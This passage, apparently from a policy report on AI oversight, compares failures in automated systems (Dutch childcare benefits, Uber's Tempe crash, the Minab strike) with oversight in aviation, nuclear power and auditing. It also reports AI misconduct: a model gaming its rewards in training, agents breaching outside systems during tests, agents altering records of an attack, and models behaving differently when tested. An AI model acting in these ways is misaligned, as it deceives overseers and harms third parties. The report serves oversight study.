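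Much of the harm came from people and rules. In 2014 the authority stopped benefits for about 300 families because investigators suspected their childminding agency. Officials also read the law as requiring them to reclaim the full benefit even if a parent had left only a small part of the costs unpaid, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began challenging the decisions in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman recommended compensation that August. The scandal became a national issue only after two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing it.

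In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. A better model would have treated applicants more fairly, but it would not have changed what happened to parents once an official suspected them of fraud.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

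On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car used AI to recognise objects around it and predict their movements. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her and never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

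Uber had put a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the car to take over if the system failed. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The system could have warned her earlier, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to reduce false alarms. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive operator to react.

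The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for failing to guard against it. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and managers rarely reviewed the in-car video that could have revealed distracted operators. The board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board's findings match experiments in which people become less careful when an automated system is usually right.

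Uber suspended its tests at once, and eight days later Arizona's governor barred it from resuming them in the state. When it returned to public roads in Pennsylvania that December, it put two people in each car. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Her case is a clear example of the "moral crumple zone", since prosecutors did not charge Uber, the company that designed her job.

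### The school strike in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The American military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports all this and says the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

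The cause of the failure is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the failure to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

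A human decision to strike does not prove that anybody checked the target properly. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 50 people had been checking around the clock, each target could have had 72 minutes of one person's time, but with five people it would have had about seven. An adequate inquiry would have to find out how many people checked this target, how long they took, how old their information was, and whether the software or a person had raised a warning. The strike is evidence that targeting failed catastrophically, but without those facts we can't tell which part of the process failed.

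### What case reports leave out

Failures are much more likely than successes to produce a report. Suppose overseers face 100 dangerous situations and stop 95 of them. If all five failures become public but only two of the successes do, a reader will see five failures in seven cases and conclude that oversight usually fails.

In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so they discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. The company described this in August, in a post prompted by the later incidents. Other developers may have made similar corrections without disclosing them, so public reports may undercount corrections. They may also undercount failures, since some remain unknown even to the organisation responsible, as Anthropic's January incident did until August.

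Incident databases do not solve this, because they depend on what becomes public. They can also count the same event more than once. The OECD's database has two entries dated 6 August, both with AI-written summaries, that appear to describe the same Meta breach. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions "system modifications" at the other company, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says there was no damage.

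A single case cannot show what would have happened under different rules. AISI contained its incident within an hour of discovering it, much faster than OpenAI did, but AISI was watching 122 runs of one exercise, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Companies also write most of the reports on their own failures. Case reports are therefore more useful for learning how oversight can fail than for estimating how often it does.

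### Who noticed first

The table compares the cases that have enough public detail. In three of them, people inside the organisation (OpenAI's team in May, the Australian government's lawyers and Sandra Palmen) noticed signs of trouble early, but their warnings did not stop the harm. Correction came quickest where the people who noticed the failure could also stop the activity, as at AISI and the software project. This suggests that an organisation should test its overseers' power to stop a system as carefully as their ability to spot a fault.

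Victims discovered the problem early when it reached them directly, as a demand for money or an intrusion their own security tools could detect. But the Australian and Dutch families needed lawyers, journalists or courts to force a correction. The victims in the Anthropic case did not notice the problem. Market pressure was not the main correction in any of these cases, because few victims were customers who could leave.

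| Case | Who was meant to oversee the system, and what could they see? | Who noticed? | How long did it take? | What corrected it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach (AI) | OpenAI's research and security teams; scattered warning signs | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face detected the intrusion | 12 days from internet access until OpenAI made the connection | The victim, then the company |
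| Anthropic's first three incidents (AI) | Anthropic and Irregular; records that they mostly had not reviewed | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 3 months | The company |
| Anthropic's fourth incident (AI) | The same | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | About 7 months | The company |
| AISI's test (AI) | AISI's staff; general security monitoring | AISI's security team; separately, the software project's maintainer | About 3 days, then 1 hour to contain | The maintainer and AISI |
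| Robodebt (simple automation) | Officials, an ombudsman and a tribunal; legal advice and complaints | Government lawyers, then people who received demands | About 5 years from the first legal warning | Court cases and public pressure |
| Dutch childcare benefits (partly AI) | Tax officials and courts; risk scores without reasons, and parents' appeals | Parents and their lawyer, then an internal adviser | More than 5 years from the 2014 cases | The press, parliament and a change in court rulings |
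| Tempe crash (AI) | One operator watching the road; managers with in-car video | Nobody in time | Tests stopped only after the death | The company and the state |
| Minab strike (AI's role disputed) | Military staff; what they saw is not established | Not established | Not established | No published official findings by 26 November |

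## Lessons from aviation, nuclear power and financial auditing

AI governance is too new to show whether oversight can last for decades. Aviation, nuclear power and financial auditing have had outside checks for much longer, and serious lapses in all three show how oversight that once worked can weaken.

### How aviation is overseen

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design once the manufacturer has shown that it meets safety standards. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it carries passengers. Pilots and mechanics need licences, and the FAA can ground any aircraft it considers unsafe.

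The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates crashes. It makes no rules and imposes no penalties, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. American law bars litigants from using the board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in lawsuits for damages.

Crashes are too rare to reveal every hazard, so pilots also report near misses. Since 1976 they have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

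Deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018, according to FAA figures in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). From 2010 to 2018, US airlines made more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so these figures do not show how much of the decline was due to oversight. Brundage and colleagues point out that such records are limited to scheduled airlines in developed countries, and that other kinds of flying are much less safe. Even these airlines still carry some risk, as in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

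### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft. For more than 50 years it has let some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf, and it expanded this arrangement in 2005. It was supposed to certify new and safety-critical designs itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks (32%) for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks (87%).

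The Boeing 737 MAX updated a 1967 design with larger engines that changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

The FAA did not know how dangerous this could be. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency, which they were not required to do.

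In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, FAA officials agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. Boeing's employees had the expertise to spot the danger but, much like Gujarat's auditors, they were paid by the company they were checking. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

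On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the control that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. A complete report might have saved them. In March 2019 MCAS contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

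The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give enough independence to the employees who represented the FAA. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House report argues that years of safe flying had made both complacent, and that they had come to treat compliance as proof of safety.

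Congress tightened the certification rules in December 2020. The FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. Yet the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

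In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and stopped Boeing from expanding production, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). That October, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the agency's methods for finding and fixing production faults were still not effective.

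The FAA has since relaxed its controls in stages. It raised its limit on MAX production from 38 to 42 a month in October 2025, after what Yamat and Funk (2025) describe as extensive inspections. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the agency let Boeing resume issuing them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, citing eight months of consistent production quality (FAA, 2026).

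### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They expected the public and the government to judge them all by the worst plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they also shared the cost of compensating victims of a serious accident at any of their plants.

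INPO describes its methods in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. They work like this:

1. About every four years, a team of roughly 18 to 25 experts inspects each plant. The team includes people who work at other plants, and it watches operators handle simulated emergencies. A smaller team visits halfway between these reviews.
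2. INPO rates the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the results to the company's chief executive. The rating is confidential.
3. It shares its reports with the operators' collective insurer, and the results affect what each company pays for insurance.
4. If a company does not fix serious problems, INPO can take the matter to its board and eventually suspend its membership.

Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from checking INPO's judgments. INPO's annual budget is about $110 million, or roughly $1.2 million for each American reactor. The per-reactor amount is similar to what Brundage and colleagues expect one moderate audit of a frontier developer to cost.

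American nuclear plants now perform well. The typical plant is available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and radiation doses and workplace accidents are close to record lows. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO and the operators took steps to reverse this.

These figures come from INPO itself, and every American operator belongs to it, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade body, NEI, credits the improvement to a combination of operators, INPO, the NRC and better-targeted rules. Inspectors have also missed serious problems. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers there found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost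 all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

INPO cannot order a plant to shut down, but the NRC can, and in 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years, but its owner had not fixed the problems. If INPO learns that an operator has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC finds out. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that INPO is more effective because its inspectors have run plants themselves. But INPO has always worked alongside a regulator that can close plants, so its record does not show what peer inspection could achieve alone.

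Having a regulator is not enough if it avoids unwelcome facts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge" while companies complied with formal procedures.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, used partnerships to keep large debts out of its published accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved those accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, so Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

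Accounting firms already inspected one another, but this did not work as well as it had in nuclear power. A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte published a favourable review of Andersen's auditing practice. Accounting firms did not share the consequences of one another's failures, and when Andersen collapsed, its rivals took over many of its clients.

In 2002 Congress replaced this system with public inspection by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board had to inspect the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The law also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. It gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers, though the audited company still paid for the audit.

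*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once the new regime began. Share prices move when profits differ from what investors expected, and they should move further if investors believe the figures. The regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor, their financial year-end and the inspection timetable. The paper could therefore compare companies already under the regime with those still waiting for it.

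For example, suppose the same surprise in profits at first moved share prices by 2.0% in both groups. Later it moves them by 2.6% at companies under the regime and 2.2% at the others. The estimated effect of the regime is 0.4 percentage points:

(2.6 − 2.0) − (2.2 − 2.0) = 0.4

Subtracting the change in the second group removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general recovery of confidence after Enron. Gipper and colleagues found that investors responded more strongly to profit news under the new regime. This shows that they trusted the accounts more, but not that the accounts were more accurate.

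Evidence about auditors' own behaviour supports the same conclusion. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of companies' internal safeguards against errors and fraud. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of these safeguards, the firm later judged more clients' safeguards inadequate. Auditors complained that inspectors often objected to reasonable differences in judgment. Some foreign governments did not let the American board inspect their auditors, and *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found that auditors whom the board could inspect did better work.

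Inspections can also become less effective if firms know what inspectors will look at. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after staff used stolen information about upcoming inspections to revise audits they had already finished. A developer that knew an auditor's test questions in advance could similarly prepare a model for them.

### The conditions for lasting oversight

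Five conditions helped oversight last in these industries, though not every industry had all five. AI has the beginnings of each.

| Condition | Example from an older industry | Closest equivalent in AI | What is harder with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed measures of failure | Deaths per 100 million passengers | Error rates; break-ins during tests | Many harms, such as wrongful loan refusals, go unnoticed |
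| Mandatory reporting | Airlines must report accidents | California's rules on critical incidents | A developer can report only what it notices |
| Independent investigators | The National Transportation Safety Board | METR's investigation at OpenAI | Access depends on the developer's permission |
| Power to stop operation | The grounding of 171 aircraft | The order against Anthropic's Fable 5 | Nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded |
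| Firms that suffer from each other's accidents | Nuclear operators' shared liability | Damage to the whole industry's reputation | A rival's accident may bring in customers |

The case for the analogy is that the older industries faced some of the same problems. The FAA approved the MAX without understanding a late change to its software. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI audit certificates lapse when a system changes, which would address the same problem in AI. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's way of certifying whole systems does not work for AI, but that its documentation standards could still apply to specifications of how an AI system should behave. A bank's approval for its lending AI, for example, could state exactly which version and which kinds of loan it covers.

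AI developers could also learn from near misses, as aviation does, but fear of lawsuits could discourage them from reporting any. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to separate the reporting of AI incidents from liability and to create independent investigation authorities. The law could keep a developer's own report out of court but let victims use other evidence, so that developers would not be worse off for reporting.

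The first objection is that AI changes quickly. A developer that released a major model every six months would release four in the two years between INPO visits. INPO partly solved this problem by monitoring plants continuously between visits, but it has decades of experience of which signs matter. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that AI's rapid change makes audits before release "a moving target", and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is airworthy.

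Harm from AI is also harder to trace to its cause than a plane crash is, because a wrongful loan refusal leaves no evidence comparable to wreckage or a flight recorder. Financial auditing is a better model here, because fraud can also stay hidden for years. The American inspectors choose which audits to examine without waiting for a company to collapse. Regulators could similarly examine a sample of a bank's loan refusals even if nobody has complained.

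AI's ability to act on its own is the difference that has no close precedent. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, but an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Agents may also interfere with the evidence, which aircraft do not do, as when agents altered some of the records of the Hugging Face attack. Investigators of AI therefore need logs that agents cannot change, and the power to stop an agent has to work before the agent can do serious harm elsewhere.

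Competition is another obstacle. In 1979 most American nuclear operators had a regional monopoly, so sharing safety information did not help a rival take their customers. Frontier developers are more like Boeing, which was under pressure to finish the MAX quickly because Airbus had a competing aircraft. But the nuclear operators' common interest in safety came partly from the law that made them share the cost of accidents. Lawmakers could give AI developers a similar interest in one another's safety, as Friedman proposes.
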